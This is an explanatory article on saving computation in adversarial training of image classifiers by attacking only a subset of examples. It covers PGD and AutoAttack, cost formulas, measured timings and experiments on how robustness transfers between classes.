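# Subsampling in adversarial training: computational cost and robustness

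## What is adversarial training, and what does it mean to subsample it?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and after ordinary training, an attacker can change the label they return by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training is the usual defence. It searches for such alterations during training and trains the network on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The search takes most of the computing time. Subsampling methods save time by running the full search for some training pictures and skipping or shortening it for the rest.

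An *adversarial example* is an input changed within a small allowed distance, called the *perturbation budget* and written ε, so that the model's loss on it is high. The loss is the number that training pushes down, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each value in a photograph by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

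Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of the weights. The same small change to each value therefore raises the total more in a picture with more pixels. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture has 3,072 values, so moving every value by 8/255 (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) raises the total by about 96 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

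### The min-max objective

The usual formal statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation keeps the network's weights θ fixed, takes a picture x with correct label y, and looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss L highest. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses over the data D. If that average came close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. But for a network of useful size, training programs only approximate the inner maximum, so this guarantee depends on how well they search for δ.

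In code, the attack runs inside the training loop. The program draws a minibatch, a small group of training examples, and attacks each one with the weights frozen. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed inputs and takes one step of gradient descent. This step needs justification because the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, provides it for continuously differentiable functions by showing that the gradient at a perturbation that maximises the loss gives a descent direction for the whole problem. Standard networks are not continuously differentiable, and the attack finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues conceded both points and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway.

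The program also can't save computation by attacking the training set once and storing the results, because the perturbations depend on the weights. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) point out in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* that every update to the network changes which perturbations are effective against it, so the program has to keep rebuilding them.

### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

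The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, searches in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This suits a budget in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest entry and so limits each pixel value separately.

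*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes K smaller steps and checks the direction again at each one. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current, already altered picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
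5. Go back to step 2 until K steps are complete.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes ε = 8/255 with ten steps of 2/255 as standard practice on CIFAR-10. On the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value can change by up to 8, in steps of 2. Four steps in one direction from the original value reach the limit, and the other six leave room for corrections. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps in 2017. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) estimates that K-step PGD training needs roughly K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

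Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether the extra steps are worth the added computation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets learned to resist FGSM but showed no robustness against PGD. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that FGSM training works with a random start before the single step, but risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robust accuracy.

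Ten steps of PGD may also fail to find the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that first-order methods, which use only gradients, would rarely find a much higher loss. That evidence was weaker than it looked, because Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with several fixed step sizes levelled off below the loss that a version with an adaptive step size could reach. A slightly imperfect search may do little harm in training, but it matters a great deal in testing.

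### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, write it for M test inputs as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

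where ŷ is the predicted label and the indicator **1** equals one when the prediction is right. Everything hangs on δᵢ. Some particular attack produced it, and if that attack missed a harmful perturbation that exists, the model gets credit for robustness it does not have. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real one.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows how far the number moves with the attack. At ε = 8/255 it classified 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. (Trained without attacks, their wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treats some loss of clean accuracy as a common price of adversarial training.)

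More PGD steps do not always strengthen the attack. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a 2019 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An adaptive-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of different attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant restored much of the gradient without changing any predictions.

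That combination, *AutoAttack*, consists of four attacks: adaptive-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss; adaptive-step PGD on a second loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. A test input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The tester has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

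RobustBench, a public leaderboard, still uses AutoAttack and reports each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) draws ten models from it, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, so the 2017 figures above are well below the best current ones.

Research on subsampling has no standard robustness test. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* uses 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Asante and colleagues report results under 50-step PGD. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, use AutoAttack, but their main experiments use an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Robust accuracies from different papers are therefore barely comparable. It is more useful to compare a subsampled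 run with full adversarial training under the same attack in the same paper.

Even that comparison depends on when training stops. *Robust overfitting* is a fall in robust test accuracy late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose robust test accuracy against 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. The standard remedy is *early stopping*, keeping the version of the network that scored best on held-out data under attack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that early stopping and weight averaging still only partly relieve the problem. If full adversarial training is scored at its last checkpoint, a subsampled run may beat it only because that checkpoint is overfitted.

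### Three ways to spend less on some examples

Full adversarial training gives every example in every minibatch the same K attack steps. A program can depart from this in three ways, and one expression covers them all:

$$\sum_i w_i\, L\big(\theta,\; x_i+\delta_i^{(K_i)},\; y_i\big)$$

Here Kᵢ is the number of attack steps that example i receives, and wᵢ is the weight of its loss in the update. Full adversarial training has Kᵢ = K and wᵢ = 1 for every example.

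A *partial attack* sets Kᵢ to K for the chosen examples and to zero for the others, which stay in training unperturbed. The *attacked fraction* ρ is the share chosen. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* uses ρ = 0.25 by default, so a quarter of each minibatch goes through PGD and the network trains on the rest unchanged. Asante and colleagues attack 20–30% and put an adjustable weight on the clean part of the loss. Each unattacked example still requires one ordinary training pass.

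*Data pruning* sets wᵢ to zero for the examples not chosen, which removes them from training for some epochs or permanently (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes networks trained for 200 epochs on the same 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures throughout, picked as the easiest, the hardest or at random, to study overfitting rather than to save time. Dolatabadi and colleagues do prune to save time, and they give the remaining examples unequal weights so that the small set can stand in for the full one. Such a set is called an *adversarial coreset*. Pruning saves both the attack and the ordinary training pass on the dropped examples, but the network learns nothing directly from them.

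The remaining option keeps every example and varies the length of the attack, with Kᵢ anywhere between zero and K. For instance, a program might stop attacking a picture as soon as the network mislabels it. Losch and colleagues mention a 2020 method of this general kind, with adaptive attack iterations. There is no sharp line between this option and weakening the attack on every example.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean loss and adversarial loss. Although this resembles attacking only part of the data, they computed both losses for each example, so every example still needed an attack and the mixture saved no computation.

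### Fixed subsets, changing subsets and minibatches

The examples to attack can be chosen once or repeatedly, and this affects which ones the network trains on in attacked form. Losch and colleagues choose them before adversarial training starts. In their example-level experiments, they first train an ordinary classifier and rank the pictures by how uncertain its predictions are. They then use the ranking to split the training set into a part A that they attack and a part B that they never attack. They keep the split fixed because they wanted to know whether robustness spreads to examples used only in clean form, which they couldn't test if the subset changed during training.

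Asante and colleagues choose which examples to attack in each minibatch, using scores from the current network, so an example skipped in one epoch may be attacked in a later one. If the choice were random with ρ = 0.25, each example would be attacked about 25 times on average over 100 epochs, and the chance of its never being attacked would be below one in a trillion. Dolatabadi and colleagues choose a new subset every few epochs and train only on that subset until the next selection.

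Reselecting the subset during training lets the selection track the network as it changes, but each selection takes extra computation. Asante and colleagues' score needs the network's output on a second, altered copy of each picture. Dolatabadi and colleagues' method builds adversarial examples for the entire training set at each selection, so it saves computation only in the epochs between selections. A fixed subset avoids this repeated computation, but the ranking used to choose it may come from a network that behaves quite differently from the one being trained.

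Subsampling differs from ordinary minibatch sampling, which also picks a few examples at a time but divides the work of an epoch without reducing it. With 50,000 training pictures, minibatches of 100 give 500 updates per epoch and minibatches of 500 give 100, but full adversarial training runs 50,000 attacks in either case. A partial attack with ρ = 0.25 runs 12,500, whatever the minibatch size.

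## Why does attacking every example cost so much, and how much can a subset save?

Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because it runs more forward-backward passes through the network. The forward half of a pass computes the loss on a picture, and the backward half computes the gradients. Ordinary training runs one pass per example, and K-step PGD training adds one for each attack step, for a total of K + 1. With K = 10, one epoch over the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 takes 550,000 passes instead of 50,000.

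A graphics processor (GPU) can attack many pictures in parallel, but the steps of each attack must run in order, because each step needs the gradient at the altered picture that the previous step produced. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, point this out when they compare PGD with their own defence, which never computes a gradient with respect to the picture and whose extra computations do not depend on one another. Doubling the number of steps, K, roughly doubles the time the attack takes, however many processors are free.

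Stored perturbations go out of date as the weights change, so the program has to repeat the attack in every epoch. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2021) calls this the main bottleneck of robust training, and adds that developers usually train a network several times to find good settings, which multiplies the computation further. A 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with K = 10 takes 55 million passes, 50 million of them for attacks.

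### What a subset saves on paper

A partial attack costs one training pass for every example plus K attack passes for a share ρ of them, or ρK on average. Choosing the subset may take computation too. Call that cost s, measured in passes per example in the training set. Then

$$C_{\text{partial}} = \rho K + 1 + s$$

Under data pruning, only a share ρ gets any passes, at K + 1 each:

$$C_{\text{pruned}} = \rho(K+1) + s$$

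With K = 10, ρ = 0.25 and a subset that takes no compute to choose (s = 0), full adversarial training takes 11 passes per example. The partial attack takes 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, which is about 3.1 times faster, and pruning takes 2.75, which is 4 times faster. These speedups are per epoch, so a pruned run that needs more epochs to reach the same accuracy saves less overall.

The training pass that a partial attack keeps for every example puts a ceiling on its savings. The speed-up is

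$$\frac{K+1}{\rho K+1+s}$$

and even with s = 0 this approaches K + 1 only as ρ approaches zero. At that point the program attacks nothing and has gone back to ordinary training. For K = 10, attacking a tenth of the examples gives a speed-up of 5.5, and attacking a hundredth gives 10. Pruning with a free choice has no such ceiling, since its speed-up is simply 1/ρ whatever the attack.

The maximum speed-up falls quickly as the attack takes fewer steps. With a single-step attack (K = 1), full adversarial training takes only 2 passes, so attacking a subset can never make training more than twice as fast, and attacking a quarter of the examples makes it 1.6 times as fast. A result from *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) fits this pattern. It combined a subset with "free" adversarial training, which uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the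 perturbation, and so leaves little separate attack time to cut. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the speed-up was 1.2 times, which saved more than ten hours.

If choosing which examples to attack takes s passes, a partial attack saves computation only when s is below (1 − ρ)K, which is 7.5 passes in the example above. Running every example forward once to score it takes about a third of a pass, which raises the total from 3.5 to 3.8 and lowers the speed-up only from 3.1 to 2.9. But with a single-step attack, the same score lowers the speed-up from 1.6 to about 1.3.

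Some selection rules exceed the limit. Dolatabadi and colleagues' coreset method attacks the whole training set before each selection, which takes about 11 passes per example at K = 10. Selecting and training on a new quarter of the data every epoch would take 13.75 passes per example, more than full adversarial training. Selecting once every 20 epochs adds only 0.55 passes per example to each epoch, which makes training 3.3 times faster than full adversarial training.

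### The count against measured times

The formulas count all passes equally, although an attack pass takes less arithmetic than a training pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference in units of one forward pass. In a training pass, the backward half computes gradients for the weights and takes about 2 units, so the full pass takes 3. An attack step computes only the gradient for the picture, which takes about 1 unit, so the full step takes 2, or about two thirds of a training pass.

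Their own training loop uses TRADES, which adds to the loss on the clean picture a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Ten attack steps take 20 units of compute, the clean outputs that guide the attack take 1, and the loss and its gradient take 6. The total is 27 units, 9 times the 3 units that ordinary training takes. By the same count, plain PGD training would take 23 units, or about 7.7 times as much as ordinary training.

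In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) assumed that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, because their profiling tool could not measure backward passes. If the same ratio applies to attack steps, the result is the simple K + 1 count. They also found that TRADES adds 30% to the arithmetic of an epoch with a one-step attack but only 8% with ten steps. Published compute multiples for "ten-step adversarial training" can differ because of details like these.

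Arithmetic is only a proxy for time. The cleanest timing series comes from Johnson and Rim, who trained a small network (two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used PyTorch on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 with minibatches of 30 and varied the number of PGD steps. The time per epoch followed a straight line:

$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \ \text{seconds}$$

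They interpret the 5.4 seconds as the time for an ordinary training epoch and the 2.65 seconds as the time to compute one input gradient for every training image. The table lists their measured times next to the formula, and the time as a multiple of an ordinary epoch next to the pass count.

| PGD steps (K) | Measured seconds per epoch | Seconds by the formula | Measured time ÷ 5.4 s | Pass count (K + 1) |
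|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 20 | 58.0 | 58.4 | 10.7 | 21 |
| 40 | 110.5 | 111.4 | 20.5 | 41 |

The linear model fits every measurement to within about 3%. However, each attack step took only about half as long as an ordinary epoch, so assuming that a step takes as long as a training pass overestimates the slowdown. Ten-step training took 6 times as long as ordinary training, while that assumption predicts 11 times.

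Training time also grows almost linearly with the number of attack steps at ImageNet scale. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) reports times for fine-tuning a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 20 epochs on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Training took 30, 36, 43, 48, 53 and 59 hours for three to eight attack steps. A linear fit gives a fixed time of about 13 hours plus 5.7 hours per step. An attack on pixels would probably add more time per step, because this attack changed features inside the network and so each step ran backward through only the later layers.

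Given these measurements, the maximum speed-up from attacking only a subset is R rather than K + 1, where R is the measured time of a full adversarial epoch divided by that of an ordinary one. If attack time is proportional to ρ and choosing the subset takes no time, the speed-up is R/(1 + ρ(R − 1)).

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.25, an epoch for Johnson and Rim's network would take about 12 seconds instead of 32, which is 2.7 times faster. The speedup could not exceed 6 however small the subset. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D, with minibatches of 128, took 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD. R is therefore 6.4, less than a third of the pass count. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that 7-step PGD training took about 7 times as long as ordinary training on two GPUs, but only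 about twice as long on eight.

| Setting | K | Pass count (K + 1) | Measured ratio R | Predicted speed-up at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Rim, one GPU | 10 | 11 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| *Ignition Phase*, one GPU | 20 | 21 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, two GPUs | 7 | 8 | about 7 | 2.8 |
| *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, eight GPUs | 7 | 8 | about 2 | 1.6 |

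The values in the last column are calculated, and none of these studies attacked only part of each minibatch. *Ignition Phase* comes closest, because it replaces whole epochs of adversarial training with ordinary ones. With 30 of 100 epochs replaced, its epoch times imply a saving of 25.3%, compared with the 28.6% predicted from the pass count. The gap is small because most epochs still include attacks, and it widens as ρ falls and ordinary training makes up more of the total time.

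### Why real savings fall short of the count

Part of the shortfall comes from reading pictures from disk, cropping and flipping them, and copying them to the GPU. The program does this once per picture per epoch, however many steps the attack has. A slow data pipeline lengthens ordinary training, so the attack adds proportionally less time and R falls. This is the most likely explanation for the eight-GPU result above, where one-step adversarial training ran about as fast as ordinary training. The six additional GPUs sped up the gradient computations but may not have sped up the data pipeline. On a machine like that, attacking only a subset saves less time because the GPUs are already idle for part of each epoch.

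Small attack batches are a harder problem because subsampling creates them. A GPU processes the examples in a batch in parallel, and batches below a certain size leave some of its capacity unused. *Kernel machines that adapt to GPUs for effective large batch training* (2018) found, for a different type of model, that time per iteration was nearly constant for small batches and rose only for larger ones. With minibatches of 30 and ρ = 0.25, each attack batch contains seven or eight pictures. If the GPU takes nearly as long to process eight pictures as 30, the partial attack saves almost no time, although the count implies a threefold saving.

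Adversarial training shows some sign of the same slack. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) describes a method that makes m copies of each minibatch and attacks them all at once, and the time per step on CIFAR-10 rose by less than a factor of m. Slack may not be the only reason, because the method also discards some examples before the weight update, and it discards more as the network improves.

The remedy is to keep the attack batches full. One way is to use larger minibatches, since a quarter of 512 is still 128 pictures. Another is to gather the chosen examples into their own minibatches, so the GPU never has to run a PGD attack on just a handful of pictures. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* describes a version of this that trains adversarially on a subset of vulnerable examples every third iteration and trains normally in the others.

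Scoring passes can also take more time than their amount of arithmetic suggests. Outside adversarial training, *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) tested rules for choosing training batches in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar internal representations. The selection calculations made up less than 3% of the arithmetic but added about 8 milliseconds to each iteration, mostly spent on scheduling work for the GPU. The rule that needed the fewest epochs ended up about 11% slower than random choice in clock time. A simpler rule needed 23 fewer epochs than random choice and finished 15% sooner. Claims about selection rules that rest on counts of epochs or passes should also be checked against clock time.

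Pruning comes closer to the speedup its formula predicts, because it reduces nearly all the work in an epoch and keeps the attack batches full. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained with TRADES on 30% of CIFAR-10, chosen by matching gradients, and cut the time per epoch from 416 to 138 seconds. This made training 3.0 times faster, while the formula predicts 3.3 times if choosing the subset takes no time. On half of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they measured a speedup of 1.9 times, against a predicted 2.

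### Full adversarial training at ImageNet scale and above

For a long time, multi-step adversarial training required too much computation to use on large datasets. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of multi-step PGD training on ImageNet. It took 53 machines or processes running in parallel, 50 to compute gradients and three as backups, with a combined minibatch of 1,600 images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) estimated that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, and described it as feasible on ImageNet only for laboratories with hundreds of GPUs. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) used a single-step attack for most of its ImageNet runs, with eight TPU cores for the smaller models and 32 or 64 for the larger ones.

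Adversarial training can take a lot of compute even on small images. The best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, largely because they added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. They estimated that matching human accuracy with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. If pruning cut that fourfold with no loss of robustness, training would still take 750 years. Debenedetti and colleagues, who spent over ten thousand GPU hours on 320 CIFAR-10 models in 2023, found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times the compute raises accuracy by a relative 2.3%, for example from 60% to about 61.4%.

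Adversarial training on web-scale data became feasible mainly because researchers used fewer attack steps and smaller images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter network on about 1.3 billion images. Their standard recipe starts with 112 × 112 pixel images and one PGD step, then moves to 224 × 224 pixels and three steps for a much shorter final stage. They rate one, two and three attack steps at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the compute, in proportion to K + 1. For the largest model, their code repository lists billions of training samples at 84 pixels across, but only 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336.

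The most expensive documented run with a stated training time is more recent. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarially trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch on web data. It took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Training ran in three stages:

| Stage | Samples | Picture size (pixels) | PGD steps |
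|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 × 112 | 2 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 × 336 | 4 |

If the compute for a pass grows with the number of pixels, this run took about 3.5 times as much compute as the same schedule without attacks. Attacking only some of the pictures could therefore have made training at most 3.5 times faster. Attacking a quarter of them would have made it about 2.2 times faster, though the measured speedup would probably have been smaller. Subsampling therefore saves less in the largest runs than the ten-step CIFAR-10 example suggests, because these runs already save much of that compute by using a short attack.

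Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports about 10 hours on one A100 GPU to make a smaller CLIP model robust on ImageNet, and about six days on four A100s for a larger one. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) extended the approach to a model with some 20 billion parameters that takes both images and text. The run lasted 9,000 iterations on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. To finish in reasonable time, the authors limited the image attack to two PGD steps and the minibatch to 24 images, six per GPU. By the pass count, a partial attack could have made that run at most three times faster. At ρ = 0.25, it would also have left each GPU with only one or two images to attack per minibatch.

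## What does a model learn when only part of the data is attacked?

Attacking only part of the data saves time but changes what training optimises. An unperturbed picture adds little to the loss as long as the network classifies it correctly and confidently, even if a tiny change would flip the label. The network's robustness therefore depends on how much the attacked pictures count in the loss, and on whether the robustness learned from them extends to the rest of the data. A short calculation gives the attacked pictures' share of the loss, but experiments are needed to test whether the robustness extends. Losch and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed ones.

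### The loss under a random subset

Suppose that at each training step the program attacks every example with probability ρ, whatever it shows, and otherwise trains on it unperturbed. Write L_clean for the average loss on unperturbed examples and L_adv for the average loss on adversarial ones. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \rho L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\rho)L_{\text{clean}} = L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,(L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}})$$

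In the second form, training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty equal to ρ times the extra loss that the attack causes. That extra loss can't be negative if the attack finds the true maximum, because the attacker can always leave the picture unchanged. Lowering ρ weakens the penalty on sensitivity to small changes in the picture.

In a hypothetical case, the program attacks a quarter of the examples (ρ = 0.25), the clean loss is 0.2 and the adversarial loss is 1.2. The adversarial terms contribute 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 and the clean terms 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so two thirds of the total loss of 0.45 comes from the attacked quarter. This share is only a rough guide to influence, since the weight updates depend on the gradients of the losses, not the size of the losses. But it explains why attacking a minority of examples can still have a large effect on training.

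At ρ = 0.5, the expected loss is the same as for the equal mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014, but training requires only half as many attacks and the loss estimate is noisier. With minibatches of 128 and ρ = 0.25, the adversarial part of each update uses about 32 images, which roughly doubles its random error compared with attacking all 128.

Loss weights can undo the shift towards clean accuracy. If each attacked example counts w_A times and each unperturbed one w_B times, the expected loss becomes

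$$w_A\,\rho L_{\text{adv}} + w_B(1-\rho)L_{\text{clean}}$$

Setting w_B = 1 and w_A = (1 − ρ)/ρ gives the two kinds of loss equal weight. In the invented example, w_A is then 3, and the adversarial terms' share of the total loss rises from 67% to 86% (0.90 of 1.05).

Published methods handle these weights differently, so two runs with the same attacked fraction may have different objectives. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* averages the adversarial loss over only the attacked examples and adds λ times the clean loss, averaged over the whole minibatch. If the attacked examples are chosen at random, the expected loss is L_adv + λL_clean, which does not depend on ρ, so attacking fewer examples adds noise but does not change the balance between the two losses. Asante and colleagues divide both sums by the minibatch size, so their balance depends on ρ. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.25,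 the first method weights the two losses equally, while the second gives the clean loss three times the weight of the adversarial loss.

### What the formula leaves out

Most image networks of the kind used here contain *batch normalisation*, layers that rescale the network's internal values by their mean and spread across the minibatch. Mixing clean and attacked pictures in a minibatch can disrupt these layers. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that the two kinds of picture produce markedly different means and spreads, and that networks became more robust when each kind had its own normalisation layers. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that this makes it difficult to choose which layers to use at test time, when it is not known whether a picture is clean or attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial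 Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids this problem by using separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures during training. At test time, it uses only the layers trained on attacked pictures.

When only part of each minibatch is attacked, batch normalisation computes its statistics over a mixture of clean and attacked examples. Alternating between clean and attacked minibatches avoids this mixture within each minibatch, but the running averages that standard batch normalisation uses at test time still combine both kinds.

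The formula also assumes a fresh draw at every step. If the program picks a set A once, attacks only A, and always trains on the remainder B unperturbed, the objective becomes

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{A}[L_{\text{adv}}] + (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{B}[L_{\text{clean}}]$$

The weights are the same, but the training loss no longer includes the adversarial loss of the unattacked examples, B. A flexible enough network could minimise this loss by becoming robust around the attacked pictures, A, and staying fragile around those in B. When A is a random sample, training resembles full adversarial training on a smaller dataset with extra clean pictures. When A contains only one class, the loss does not reward robustness for the other classes, so any they gain has transferred from the attacked class.

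### How Losch and colleagues tested the spread

Losch and colleagues built their study, *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, around such a fixed split, made either by class, so that A might hold all the cats, or by example. The hard examples are those on which their ordinary classifier was least certain, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\Big(-\sum_{i} p_i^{(e)}(x)\log p_i^{(e)}(x)\Big)$$

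Here p_i^(e)(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class i after epoch e, and M is the number of epochs. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain. With ten classes, it is highest, at about 2.3, when the classifier gives all ten the same probability. Because the score is an average over epochs, it is high for pictures on which the classifier stayed unsure for much of its training. The score of a class is the average score of its pictures.

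The experiments used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes that leaves out near-duplicates such as closely related dog breeds. The training attack was seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR and 3.0 for ImageNet-200. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image moves each value by about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes up to 3.5 times as large in ℓ2 norm.

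The evaluation used the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy against AutoAttack, measured on a tenth of the validation images after each drop in the learning rate. The other nine tenths were used to test that checkpoint. Full adversarial training used the same early stopping, so robust overfitting does not distort the comparison.

### Attacking a single class

With no attacks in training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was practically zero for every class. Attacking only the cat images raised it to 37.8% on the other nine classes, a little over half of the roughly 72% that full adversarial training averages on them. Attacking only the car images raised it to 17.1% on the nine classes other than cars. Attacking any one of the remaining eight classes gave a result between these two, and attacking any animal class helped more than attacking any vehicle class.

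The animal classes also have higher entropy, and Losch and colleagues conclude that robustness learned on hard classes transfers better to other classes. Visual similarity explains much less. The network trained on attacked cars classified 35% of attacked trucks correctly, while the one trained on attacked birds classified 56% correctly. The cat network was right on 53% of trucks but only 25% of dogs and 16% of deer. Trucks are easier to defend in general (81% under full adversarial training, compared with 53% for dogs and 60% for deer), but allowing for this does not reverse the cat network's advantage on trucks.

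Robustness also spreads less to the other classes as the budget grows. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, attacking the cats produced 58.0% on the other classes. With a budget of 1.0, attacking the cats produced 12.0% and attacking the cars produced 3.1%.

A further experiment added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, taken from CIFAR-100, and attacked only that class. With 2,500 pictures of rodents as the extra class, robust accuracy on the ten original classes reached 33.3%, even though none of their pictures were attacked in training. This was nearly twice the robust accuracy from attacking 5,000 pictures of cars.

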